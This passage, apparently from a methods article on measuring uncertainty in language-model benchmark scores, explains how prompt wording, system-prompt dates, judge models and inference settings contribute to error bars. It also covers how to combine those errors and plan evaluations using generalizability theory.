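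Karmakar and Chatterjee left out the fifth variant because of a fault in their scoring code. That variant asks the model to reason step by step, but the scorer marked a reply correct only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. On ARC-Challenge, a four-option science test, the accuracy of five models fell from 71–90% to 10–20%, which is worse than guessing. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", they recovered 94% of the loss. They could instead have repaired the scorer and kept the variant. After the repair, the five models averaged 75.5% on it, compared with 79.6% on the other four variants.

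The remaining spreads may also reflect answers that were cut off. The accuracy of one version of DeepSeek-R1 on SST-2 varied by 91.6 points, so its worst score was at most 8.4%, while guessing would get about half the reviews right. The model was trained to reason at length, but the audit allowed only 32 tokens for each answer, so it may often have run out of tokens before answering.

Even without a fault, a single setting can cause most of a range. One of the four variants puts the instruction before the text instead of next to the request for an answer. On AG News, a test of sorting news items by topic, Llama-3.2-3B scored 47.1 points lower with this variant than its average on the other three, and its whole spread is 53.6 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend stating where the instruction is placed. This is more useful than an error bar because readers can then choose the better position.

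### Settings that somebody picked by hand

The standard deviations in the table above settle at 0.89 because the calculation draws wordings at random, but the team's real wordings are not a random sample. The same few people wrote all of them, so they probably resemble one another more than wordings from five separate teams would, and 0.89 may be too low. If the team had tried to make its wordings as different as possible, it might be too high. No formula can correct for this because nobody has a list of all reasonable wordings to compare with the sample. The team could get closer to a random sample by asking ten colleagues to each write an instruction without seeing the others, and then drawing five at random.

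Dates are easier because everyone can agree on the population, which is the set of days on which somebody might run the test. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published results for nine open-weight models tested with every date of 2024, changing only the date in the system prompt. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers, so the differences between dates contain no answer noise. They also used a language model to screen for questions whose answers depended on the date, and it found none.

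These are the gaps between each model's best and worst date, in points:

| Test | Average over nine models | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.81 | 7.32 |

The first three tests are multiple choice, with answers read directly from the probabilities the model gives the option letters. Their gaps average 2.52 points. On GSM8K and HumanEval the model writes a long answer, so a different date can change an early word and everything that follows from it. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step on MMLU also made its score more sensitive to the date. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average multiple-choice gap was similar, at 2.27 points. In machine translation, the best and worst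 dates differed by up to 2.84 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gets its date from the company's servers, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had to wait for the date to change. They tested the model on each day from December 3 to December 9, 2025, and its multiple-choice scores varied by up to 4 points, most on GPQA. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score. This range is not directly comparable with those of the other models, because a range tends to grow with the number of draws. Seven draws from a normal distribution span 2.7 standard deviations on average, and a year of daily draws spans about 5.9, so the range for GPT-5.1 would probably have grown if the test had continued.

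No date was consistently better. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the time of year had a median of 0.02. When one model scored above its yearly average on a date, another did the same about as often as chance would predict, and two models moved in the same direction on 51% of dates. An evaluator therefore can't pick a better date or correct one model's score using another's. Scores with no date fell within the range of scores with one.

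The study gives enough information to compare a range with a standard deviation in one case. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU varied over the year with a standard deviation equal to 0.78% of its average. Using its 67.0% score without a date as an approximate average, the standard deviation is about 0.52 points. The range is about four times as large, at 2.11 points. The model's score on an arbitrary day would typically be about half a point from its yearly average, which is much less alarming than a 2.11-point gap between its worst and best scores.

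The ratio is also below the 5.9 expected for a normal distribution, so the scores have fewer extreme values than normally distributed scores would. The half-range of 1.06 points would overstate the standard deviation by a factor of two, while dividing the range by √12 gives 0.61, which is fairly close. Even with a well-defined population, the right way to convert a range to a standard deviation depends on the shape of the distribution, so it is better to publish the standard deviation itself.

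The large gaps on GSM8K may partly reflect a small number of questions. Eight of the nine gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that each run used about 132 questions, although the study lists 1,319 for this test. The date seems to matter mainly where the model is unsure. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% on questions where the date never changed the answer, and 42% where it did. If each date changes such answers more or less at random, the effects partly cancel over many questions, and a gap of 7.75 points on 132 questions would shrink to about 2.5 on 1,319. The date would then act more like random noise in the answers than like a systematic error.

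Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template or, failing that, fixing and reporting it. A fixed date makes a score reproducible, but the score still includes whatever effect that date happens to have. The invented team could randomly choose a different date for each of its four passes. This requires no extra passes and halves the standard deviation that the date contributes.

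### One judge or the average of three

If the team reports its own judge's score of 72.0%, the uncertainty is how far a single judge's score typically falls from the average across all the judges the team might have picked, estimated at 1.97 points. If it reports the average of the three judges, 72.3%, the uncertainty drops to 1.97/√3, or 1.14 points, because some of the differences between judges cancel. For wording, the average of the five scores is 72.0%, and reporting it would reduce the uncertainty from 0.89 points to 0.89/√5, or 0.40 points.

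The smaller figure applies only if the three judges represent a wider population, and it is the uncertainty in that population's average. Another evaluator who uses a fourth judge should expect a larger difference from the team's average, typically √(1.97² + 1.14²) = 2.3 points. If the team claimed only that these three judges give an average of 72.3%, the choice of judge would add no uncertainty, but few readers would care about that claim.

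In measurement science, JCGM divides the standard deviation by √*n* because it is describing independent repeated observations of one quantity. In physics, Barlow quotes the average of several theoretical models of equal standing with the full standard deviation. He doesn't explain why, but this makes sense because rival models are not repeated attempts at the same measurement, and the average of ten wrong models may be just as wrong as any one of them.

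This distinction separates the team's two conditions, wording and judge. The team's claim is about questions "asked plainly", which means an average over plain wordings, so each wording it adds brings its estimate closer to that average. With judges, the team wants the share of answers that are actually right. If all language models grade confident half-right answers too generously, the average of a hundred judges will also be too high, and only human grades would reveal the error, because it won't show up in the standard deviation between judges. Until the team has human grades, it would be wise to keep the full 1.97, even if it switches to the average over judges.

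Three judges are also too few to give a reliable standard deviation. JCGM gives the relative uncertainty of a standard deviation from *n* normally distributed values as about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)). This is 10% for 50 values, 24% for 10, 35% for the team's five wordings and 50% for its three judges, so the standard deviation of 1.97 could easily be 1 or 3. The usual remedy is to base the confidence interval on the *t*-distribution, which allows for this uncertainty. With three values, the multiplier for 95% confidence rises from 1.96 to 4.30, and the interval around the average of the judges widens from ± 2.2 points to ± 4.9.

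The team set its baseline before varying anything and has no strong reason to change its result. It keeps 72.0%, with uncertainties of 0.89 points for wording and 1.97 points for the judge.

### Noise in the uncertainty itself

The 0.89 for wording is partly answer noise, which is 0.4 points on each of the five scores. The 1.97 for the judge contains much less answer noise, because all three judges graded the same stored answers.

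Barlow discusses the equivalent problem in physics, where a simulation with too few events gives a noisy estimate of a shift. He considers adding the noise in quadrature as one more uncertainty, subtracting it in quadrature because noise makes shifts look larger than they are, and leaving the estimate alone. For the team's wordings, adding gives 0.97 points, subtracting gives 0.79, and leaving it alone gives 0.89.

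Barlow uses a puzzle to show why the first two can both seem right. Somebody picks a whole number *x*, then raises or lowers it by 1 at random and reveals the result, *y*. The task is to estimate *x*². If *y* is 5, then *x* was 4 or 6, and *x*² was 16 or 36. The average is 26, so it seems right to add 1 to *y*². But if *x* is 5, then *y* will be 4 or 6, and *y*² will average 26, so it seems right to subtract 1. The argument for adding assumes that 4 and 6 were equally likely to begin with, and Barlow points out that numbers can't all be equally likely if their range has no limit. He concludes that subtracting is technically correct, because it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions.

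In a single case, however, subtraction can give an absurd result. If *y* is 0, subtracting 1 gives a square of −1. This would happen to the team with the order of its examples, where the five scores have a variance of 0.07. That is less than the 0.16 expected from noise, so subtraction leaves a variance of −0.09. Over many conditions, these negative values would balance overestimates, but Barlow doubts that any referee would accept a systematic error that shrank because somebody had investigated another effect.

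He advises physicists to do neither, but to ignore the noise if it is small and run more simulation if it is large, until it becomes small. The team keeps 0.89, because the difference between 0.79 and 0.97 is small compared with the statistical uncertainty of 1.9 points. With only one pass per wording, the noise would have been 0.8 points, about as large as the effect, and the team should then have run more passes.

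### Conditions that nobody can vary

An evaluator who rents a model usually can't choose its inference engine, and one who has already spent the budget can't go back and try more prompts. JCGM accepts that laboratories don't have time to vary every conceivable cause of uncertainty, so they have to estimate the effects of some from earlier measurements, manufacturers' specifications, calibration certificates and handbooks. These estimates can be as reliable as measured ones, especially when the measurements rest on few observations. A good study of twenty judges on similar questions might give the team a better estimate than its own three judges would.

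The evaluator has to find out what a borrowed figure represents before converting it to a standard uncertainty. JCGM divides the half-width of a 95% interval by 1.96 and a maximum error by √3 (equivalently, the full width by √12). A range over *n* settings needs to be divided by *d*₂(*n*), if the settings were roughly a random sample.

It is harder to judge whether the source resembles the new case. JCGM allows a laboratory to reuse the scatter from an earlier occasion if the readings were close enough for it to be useful. An evaluator who can't control the date might borrow the 0.52 points found for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. But the nine models in that study had gaps of 1.4 to 3.5 points on MMLU alone, so the borrowed figure could be wrong by a factor of two. A test with longer answers or fewer questions would probably need a larger figure.

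JCGM also warns against counting an effect twice. If the date changed between the evaluator's own passes, the variation between those passes already includes its effect, and adding a borrowed figure for the date would count it again.

Some published figures are unsuitable for estimating the team's uncertainty. In the experiment on five inference engines described earlier, accuracies differed by up to 16.6 points. Dividing that range by 2.33 gives a standard deviation of 7.1 points, which is much larger than any variation the team has measured. The difference is probably partly due to a fault in at least one engine's set-up, which the team's engine may not share.

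In that situation the evaluator should say that the effect is unmeasured, for example that the score comes from one company's servers and nobody has tested the effect of the engine. Omitting the condition without comment would amount to claiming that it adds no uncertainty. If the evaluator declares the gap, readers at least know where to look when a second laboratory gets a different score. Evaluators can't declare a condition they haven't thought of, and JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognized effect contributes to the error of a result but not to its stated uncertainty.

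## Combining several uncertainties into one

The invented team has two systematic uncertainties, 0.89 points for wording and 1.97 for the judge, and wants to combine them into a single figure to report beside its statistical uncertainty of 1.9. Seryakov says that if the conditions influence the result independently, the researcher can "calculate a mean root squared", but taken literally, that phrase describes the wrong calculation.

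### Why the squares add

Suppose the team's wording shifts the score by an unknown amount *w* and its judge shifts it by *j*. Over all the wordings and judges the team might have picked, both shifts average zero. The score is then wrong by *w* + *j*, and the square of that error is

(*w* + *j*)² = *w*² + *j*² + 2*wj*.

The average of the squared error is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the choice of wording had no bearing on the choice of judge, positive and negative values of *wj* cancel on average, and what remains is

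σ² = σ_w² + σ_j².

As a simplified example of how errors can cancel, suppose the wording shifts the score by either +0.89 or −0.89 points and the judge shifts it by either +1.97 or −1.97, with all four combinations equally likely. The total error is then 2.86, 1.08, −1.08 or −2.86 points. The squares of these four numbers average 4.67, which has a square root of 2.2. Simply adding the two uncertainties would give 2.9, but that assumes both shifts always go in the same direction. Barlow calls adding in quadrature "a friendly fact" because an upward fluctuation in one quantity may cancel a downward one in another.

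Seryakov's phrase sounds like the root mean square, which divides the sum of the squares by their number before taking the root. That gives √(4.67/2) = 1.5 points, less than the judge's contribution alone. If the team tested a third condition and found no effect, the figure would drop to 1.2, so a researcher could shrink the error bar by testing things that don't matter. Seryakov presumably meant the root of the sum, which is the usual rule in physics and assumes the independence he mentions.

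The team can now write its result as 72.0 ± 1.9 (statistical) ± 2.2 (systematic). The statistical error, which comes from the sample of questions, is independent of the error from wording and judge, so the two also combine in quadrature, for a total of 2.9. The 2.2 covers only wording and judge, because the team hasn't yet tried another date or inference engine.

### Sources that move together

When two sources are correlated, the middle term doesn't vanish:

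σ² = σ_w² + σ_j² + 2ρσ_wσ_j.

This is the formula for the error on a shift, but with the sign of the last term reversed because the team is now adding two quantities rather than subtracting them. With ρ = 0, the uncertainties add in quadrature. With ρ = 1, the right-hand side becomes (σ_w + σ_j)², so fully correlated uncertainties add as a plain sum, here 2.9. With ρ = −1, they partly cancel and leave 1.1.

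Barlow illustrates how much the correlation can matter with a cylinder of radius 123 ± 2 mm and height 456 ± 3 mm. Dividing its volume by its surface area gives 48.4 mm. Treating the errors on the volume and area as independent gives an uncertainty of 1.89 mm. But both quantities depend on the same radius, so an error in the radius shifts them in the same direction and partly cancels in the ratio, which reduces the correct uncertainty to 0.62 mm.

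For evaluators, the correlation more often makes the error larger. Suppose the team tests its model on a second set of questions, uses the same judge, and averages the two scores. If it treated the judge's errors on the two sets as independent, it would report an uncertainty of 1.97/√2 = 1.4 points for the average. But a judge that scores too generously on one set probably does so on the other, and in that case the uncertainty is still 1.97 points.

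### Where to spend the effort

Squaring makes large uncertainties count for much more than small ones. These are the contributions to the team's total:

| Source | Uncertainty (points) | Square | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.97 | 3.88 | 47% |
| Choice of questions | 1.84 | 3.39 | 41% |
| Wording | 0.89 | 0.79 | 10% |
| Randomness in the answers | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2% |
| Total | 2.87 | 8.22 | 100% |

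Removing the wording effect completely would lower the total only from 2.9 to 2.7. With 2,000 questions the total would still be about 2.4, and no number of questions could bring it below 2.2.

It is better to reduce the judge's uncertainty first. Having people regrade some answers, as in the earlier example, would lower it to 0.6 points and the total to 2.2. This requires knowing the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers to within 2 points. If that rate is 6%, people would have to grade about 140 wrong answers, or about 470 answers picked at random, which is probably less work than writing 1,500 new questions with reference answers. The choice of questions would then be the largest source of uncertainty, and expanding the test to 2,000 questions would cut the total from 2.2 to 1.4.

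Real evaluations can have the same imbalance. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared prompts, rating scales and models for LLM judges, and found that the choice of model caused the most variation. In a task where judges classified answers as accurate or not, detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points, while switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

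When one source dominates the combined uncertainty, the total is also only as well known as that source. The team's 1.97 could easily be 1 or 3, so its total of 2.2 could easily be 1.3 or 3.1. Calculating the wording effect to another decimal place would not help.

### Testing whether the effects add

The derivation started from an error of *w* + *j*. Picking the wording and the judge separately makes the choices independent, but their effects may still interact instead of simply adding. The team can only find out by trying combinations.

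The second wording lowered the score by 1.1 points, and the strictest judge lowered it by 1.5. If the effects add, the combined score should be 72.0 − 1.1 − 1.5 = 69.4. Suppose the strictest judge regrades the stored answers to the second wording and the score is 67.8, 1.6 points lower than predicted.

Before calling this an interaction, the team has to estimate the noise in the comparison, which uses four scores with 0.4 points of answer noise each. Independent noise would combine to 0.8 points, but both judges graded the same answers under each wording, so much of it cancels. If 0.4 points remain, the discrepancy is four standard errors, which is large enough to take seriously even if it was the largest of the eight combinations of a new wording with a new judge.

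The second wording would then lower the score by 1.1 points with the team's own judge and 2.7 with the strict one, and neither figure would measure the effect of the wording alone. The team should read the answers on which the judges disagree, in case one judge is penalising something irrelevant, such as length. If it finds no such problem, it can treat the interaction between wording and judge as a third source of uncertainty. An interaction with a standard deviation of 0.8 points would raise the systematic uncertainty from 2.2 to 2.3. Messing likewise adds the variances of independent effects and estimates the interactions between pairs separately.

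Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran a complete set of combinations. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and the score ran from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning that the models were level. Yorke changed the judge's instructions in three ways and tried all eight combinations. Putting accuracy first moved the score by −0.49 points, asking for a verdict without reasoning moved it by −4.09, and describing the task as coding assistance moved it by +0.47. The shifts for the combinations were close to the sums:

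| Changes made together | Sum of separate shifts | Observed shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| Verdict only, coding description | −3.62 | −3.52 |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −4.58 | −3.96 |
| All three | −4.11 | −3.71 |

The largest discrepancy is about 0.6 points. The 95% intervals on the observed shifts extend roughly 1.5 points either way, so a one-point interaction could have gone undetected.

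Other judges do interact with their instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared several judges and prompting strategies in multiple languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy 1.2%, but their interaction explained 5.6%. One judge, Gemma 27B, gave much lower scores than the others when its prompt contained no examples, but normal scores under the other strategies. An evaluator who tested the strategies on a single judge could have concluded that prompting hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on the judge.

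### Six sources or one?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who tested models with every date of 2024, also compared the date with five other sources of variation for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. They changed one thing at a time and divided the standard deviation of the accuracy by its average:

| Source | Settings tried | Variation relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| System instruction | 6 wordings | 0.78% |
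| Order of the answer options | 5 random orders | 0.75% |
| Batch size (questions processed together) | 8 sizes from 1 to 128 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 formats | 0.52% |
| GPU model | 3 models | 0.48% |

Added in quadrature, these give a total relative uncertainty of 1.6%, or about 1.1 points on an accuracy of 67%. No single source dominates. Holding the date fixed would still leave 1.4%, so reducing the total substantially would require addressing several sources.

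But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues never varied two of these sources together, so the 1.6% is a prediction, and it may be too high because every source might be changing the same few answers. As with GSM8K, each run probably used far fewer questions than the study lists, since nearly all the gaps between the best and worst dates on MMLU are whole multiples of 1/285. With about 285 questions, the six standard deviations in the table correspond to between 0.9 and 1.5 questions.

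The mechanism makes this plausible. Batch size and GPU model both act through rounding errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a rounding error changes the model's choice of word only if it exceeds the gap between the two most likely words. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a small model on the same text alone and in batches of 32, and compared 32,640 choices of the next word. Batching changed 62 of them, all among the 4.3% of choices where the top two candidates were closest. Larger disturbances also mostly affect choices where the top candidates are close. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), small edits to French questions turned right answers into wrong ones most often where the model's top two answers had been nearly tied. The date also changed answers mainly where Llama was unsure.

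In Yorke's data, such changes were concentrated in certain prompts. If her seven alternative set-ups had changed verdicts independently of one another, we would expect the verdict to change under all seven for fewer than one of the 496 prompts, and under none for about 22. The actual numbers were 30 and 162. Some of this concentration comes from the design, because she compared every set-up with the same default run, and in four of the seven she asked for only a verdict.

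How much this matters for the total depends on what happens to a borderline answer when two things change at once. There are at least three possibilities for Llama's six sources:

- Each source affects different answers. The variances add, and the total is 1.6%.
- A few answers are coin tosses, and any change tosses them again. Changing six things still leaves one toss per answer, so the total is about 0.8%, no more than the date alone. Quadrature would be counting one instability six times.
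- Each source nudges the gap between the top two answers, and the nudges accumulate. Six nudges reach more questions than one, but not six times as many. If the nudges are random and independent and the gaps near zero are evenly spread, the variance of the score grows in proportion to the size of the nudge, not its square, and the total is about 1.1%.

Studies of other models suggest that these uncertainties do not all come from the same instability. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about a video from a few of its frames. When a model's answer probabilities were averaged over three sets of frames, shifting the frames changed 10.1% of answers instead of 18.2%. But the share that changed with the order of the options was almost the same, at 53.1% before averaging and 53.4% after. Answers with a small gap between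 the top two options were still the most likely to change with the order. Frame choice and option order therefore seem to act separately on answers that were already close, rather than changing answers at random.

The sources of uncertainty also differ in how many answers they change. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) found that swapping the order of options changed 38–73% of small models' answers, while changing the batch size changed at most 3%. A large enough disturbance also changes which questions are vulnerable. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured how often reordering the options changed each answer in two small models. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 left the same questions fragile, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 between the per-question rates. With 4 bits, the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.64. The precision formats in the date study all use at least 16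 bits, so they are relatively mild disturbances.

A fairly small experiment could settle this for Llama. Each run would use the same questions but a random date, batch size, numerical precision, GPU, option order and system instruction. The standard deviation of the scores, relative to their average, should be near 0.8%, 1.1% or 1.6%. Fifty runs, far fewer than the 365 the study used for the date, would measure it to within about 10%, which is enough to tell these values apart. The separate figures for the six conditions would have to be equally precise, though, and those for GPU and numerical precision are based on three settings each. Recording which answers change when each condition varies alone would help explain the result but couldn't replace the combined runs, because random changes and consistent shifts can affect the same questions.

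The hypothetical team's two sources of uncertainty are less likely to overlap in this way, because changing the prompt wording affects what the model writes, while changing the judge affects only the score that text receives.

### How combined uncertainties have held up in physics

Physicists have quoted uncertainties for long enough that we can check how accurate those uncertainties were. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2018) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty. Where a measurement had separate statistical and systematic uncertainties, he added them in quadrature. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors followed a normal distribution, about 5% of pairs would disagree by more than twice their combined uncertainty,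 and almost none by more than five times.

| Measurements | More than 1 error apart | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |

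In physics and medicine, stated errors are a fair guide to the usual disagreement between results but a very poor guide to the rare large ones. In particle physics, the stated uncertainty of a difference has to be multiplied by 3.7, instead of the usual 1.96, to cover 95% of the differences. Suppose a second laboratory evaluates the hypothetical team's model with its own questions, wording and judge, and also has a total uncertainty of 2.9 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the two scores should be within 8 points of each other 95% of the time. If evaluators' errors behave like particle physicists', that range widens to 15 points.

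This and Barlow's complaint that the LEP experiments agreed too well because physicists had inflated their errors can both be true. Bailey estimates that the typical error in physics is only 0.7 to 0.8 times the stated one, although he can't tell whether this is because physicists overstate their uncertainties or because shared methods and expectations make their results agree. Enlarging the error bar to include checks that passed makes ordinary results appear to agree better, but it does very little to cover an error ten times larger than expected.

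Replacing quadrature with a plain sum would not fix the problem either, although it could in theory, because errors with extremely heavy tails (a Cauchy distribution) do add that way. When Bailey recalculated the differences with plain sums, they all became smaller relative to the stated error, but the ratio of large disagreements to small ones stayed about the same.

He attributes the large disagreements mainly to mistakes and to effects that nobody thought of. For LEP's first five years, nobody there knew that trains on a nearby railway were disturbing the magnets and so affecting the measured mass of the Z boson. Germany's national measurement institute published a value of the gravitational constant that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and took eight years to trace the fault to an assumption about one component.

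Estimating a systematic uncertainty from only a few variations, such as the team's three judges, also produces heavy tails, though Bailey thinks this explains few of the cases in his data. He found much lighter tails when six experienced national laboratories compared physical standards, such as those for mass and length. These laboratories share their methods and compare results regularly. When they analysed chemical samples, however, their tails were about as heavy as other laboratories'.

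## Estimating all the variations together and comparing models

The invented team has so far changed one condition at a time, then tried a single combination of wording and judge, which revealed an interaction. It could learn more from the 10,000 answers it already has, which come from asking 500 questions four times in each of five wordings. If all three judges grade those answers, the team will have 30,000 grades covering every combination of question, wording and judge. One statistical model fitted to those grades can estimate how much the questions, wordings, judges and interactions each add to the uncertainty. The model can also predict the error bar of a test that nobody has run yet, so it is often worth fitting one to a small pilot before running the full evaluation.

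### Dividing up the variance

The method comes from educational testing, where a student's mark depends partly on which essay question came up and which examiner read the answer. Classical test theory combines these sources of variation into a single error term. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates a separate variance for each source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and AI raters of an American exam in Chinese.

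*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the two stages of this work in a tutorial on using language models as raters. In the first, the researcher crosses the conditions, for example by using every prompt with every model, and estimates the variance from each source. In the second, the researcher uses those variances to project how reliable the average score would be with other numbers of prompts, models and runs.

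A simplified formula for the invented team is

Var(score) = σ_Q²/*n*_Q + σ_W²/*n*_W + σ_J²/*n*_J + σ_WJ²/(*n*_W *n*_J) + σ_E²/(*n*_Q *r*).

The five variances come from the questions, the wordings, the judges, the interaction between wording and judge, and the randomness in the answers. The team averages over *n*_Q questions, *n*_W wordings and *n*_J judges, with *r* answers to each question in total. Each source's contribution shrinks only when the team averages over more of that source. Adding questions does not reduce the terms for wordings, judges or their interaction, so error bars that ignore these terms become more misleading as a benchmark grows. Full versions of the formula also include the interactions between questions and the other conditions.

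The fit separates the sources by subtracting the variation that the other sources would have produced anyway. Barlow considered this subtraction technically correct, and it leaves a variance of about 0.6 for wording. When the result is negative, as it was for the order of the examples, the usual software returns zero. Messing says such zeros are routine when the true variance is small and advises researchers to report them openly.

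Suppose the full fit gives the team a variance of 3.4 from its 500 questions, 0.16 from four passes, 0.6 from wording, 3.9 from the judge and 0.6 from their interaction. The total is 8.66, a standard error of 2.9 points. The formula then gives the standard error for other designs:

| Design | Answers | Grades | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (500 questions, 1 wording, 1 judge, 4 passes) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.9 |
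| 2,000 questions | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2.4 |
| 5 wordings, one pass each | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2.8 |
| 3 judges | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2.4 |
| 5 wordings (one pass each) and 3 judges | 2,500 | 7,500 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 questions, 5 wordings (one pass each) and 3 judges | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 |

Adding two judges helps about as much as writing 1,500 new questions and is far less work. Using five wordings once each helps slightly more than using one wording four times and takes little more effort.

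These figures treat the judges as random draws from a wider population, and the target is the average grade that population would give. If the team makes a claim only about the average grade from these three judges, the judges are a *fixed* condition, their terms drop out, and the standard error in the fifth row falls from 2.2 to 1.9. The tutorial treats prompts and runs as random but allows models to be either fixed or random. The team still needs human grades, because treating judges as fixed or random doesn't account for a fault that all judges share.

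### Results from three benchmarks

Messing calls his version of this method *total evaluation error*. He recommends a pilot with at least 30 questions, three prompts and five repeats, or about 450 model calls. He applied the method to several kinds of evaluation. For every one judged by a language model, he projected that averaging over several judges would reduce the variance more than any other single change.

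AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. It sends a model prompts from 12 hazard categories, and other models judge whether the responses are safe. The judge panel accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Using three prompts with three judges instead of one of each cut the error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The cut would have been 67% if every source of variance had shrunk to a ninth, so a good part of the remaining error must come from sources that more prompts and judges don't average out, such as the choice of test questions.

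An appendix gives a worked example with 141 items, five prompts, three judges, three temperatures and eight repeats. The share of safe responses was 94.2%, plus or minus 2.8 points (95% interval). The largest component of the variance was an interaction involving the judges, who disagreed about particular responses as well as differing in overall strictness. Using one judge instead of three would have raised the variance of the final score by 106%. Doubling the number of items would have lowered it by 38.7%, while adding five more repeats, the easiest change to make, would have lowered it by less than 0.1%.

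On MMLU, the questions were the largest source of variation. MMLU has an answer key, so no judge is involved, and prompt wording mattered little once Messing had excluded the variant that left responses unfinished. At larger budgets, allocating model calls according to the pilot's projections roughly halved the error compared with a standard strategy with the same budget. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 97% of the time. Intervals that didn't account for prompt variation fell a little short of 95% at the two smallest budgets, containing the true accuracy 91% and 93% of the time.

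The failure was worse on Chatbot Arena. Messing had three judges grade 4,676 of the site's matches using five prompts. He then simulated an evaluator who uses one judge and one prompt. With 100 matches, the naive 95% intervals had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. Intervals that included the judge and prompt variance kept their coverage at 95% or above.

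The target in this simulation was the average over the same three judges and five prompts, so a single judge that differs from the panel is wrong by definition. The 78% therefore shows what the formula predicts, but not that the panel is right. Messing's comparison with human voters is better evidence that the panel is right. Averaging over the panel raised agreement with the individual voter from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked the better of two answers.

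MLCommons paid Messing's salary for this work, and he has worked for it as a contractor since 2026. He also discloses investments in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and TSMC, and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. His results are unflattering to AILuminate, but MLCommons has an interest in methods that its benchmarks could adopt.

### Borrowing information from other models

The NIST report on benchmark and generalized accuracy, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), also fits one statistical model to all the data, but for a different purpose. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They used *generalized linear mixed models*, which can give each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relate both to the chance of a right answer. In a simple version, a language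 model with a 50% chance of answering one question correctly has a 73% chance on a question one unit easier.

Since all 22 language models answer the same questions, each model's answers help estimate how hard the questions are. When the assumptions hold, estimating all the variations together gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging the scores, with similar central estimates. It can also help identify odd questions. The difficulty labels from GPQA's question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

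NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model is then better on the benchmark's questions, but the evaluator can't tell which would do better on new ones. NIST's report divides the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. It leaves out prompts and judges, the sources that matter most to the invented team.

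Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs, especially of agents, often vary more than they would if each task were an independent coin toss with a fixed chance of success. Accounting for this extra variation barely changed the ranking of agents on the two benchmarks they studied, but standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Evaluators should therefore estimate the noise between runs from repeated runs rather than from a simple formula.

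### How far to trust a pilot

A pilot with three prompts and three judges estimates two of its most important variances from three values each. In Messing's simulations, the prompt variance estimate had an average bias below 4% with three or more prompts. Overestimates and underestimates therefore nearly balance over many pilots, but the team runs only one, and its estimate could be far off because a standard deviation estimated from three values has a relative uncertainty of about 50%.

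Pilots seem more useful for deciding where to spend money than for calculating the final error bar. Messing simulated what happens when an evaluator pilots on one model and applies the results to another. Projecting from a strong model with little noise to a cheaper, noisier one gave errors of 55–59%, and projecting the other way gave errors of 127–154%. Yet the first improvement chosen from the pilot was wrong in only 9–13% of cases. A rough estimate is enough to identify a source of uncertainty that is much larger than the rest.

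The formula also assumes that prompts are *exchangeable*, meaning that the tested prompts are like random draws from all the acceptable ones. Messing acknowledges that paraphrases written by a language model may be more alike than prompts written by separate researchers, which would make the estimate too low. His checks suggest that unequal prompts have little effect on the accuracy of the projections, but a simulation requires someone to specify the whole population of prompts, which nobody knows in practice.

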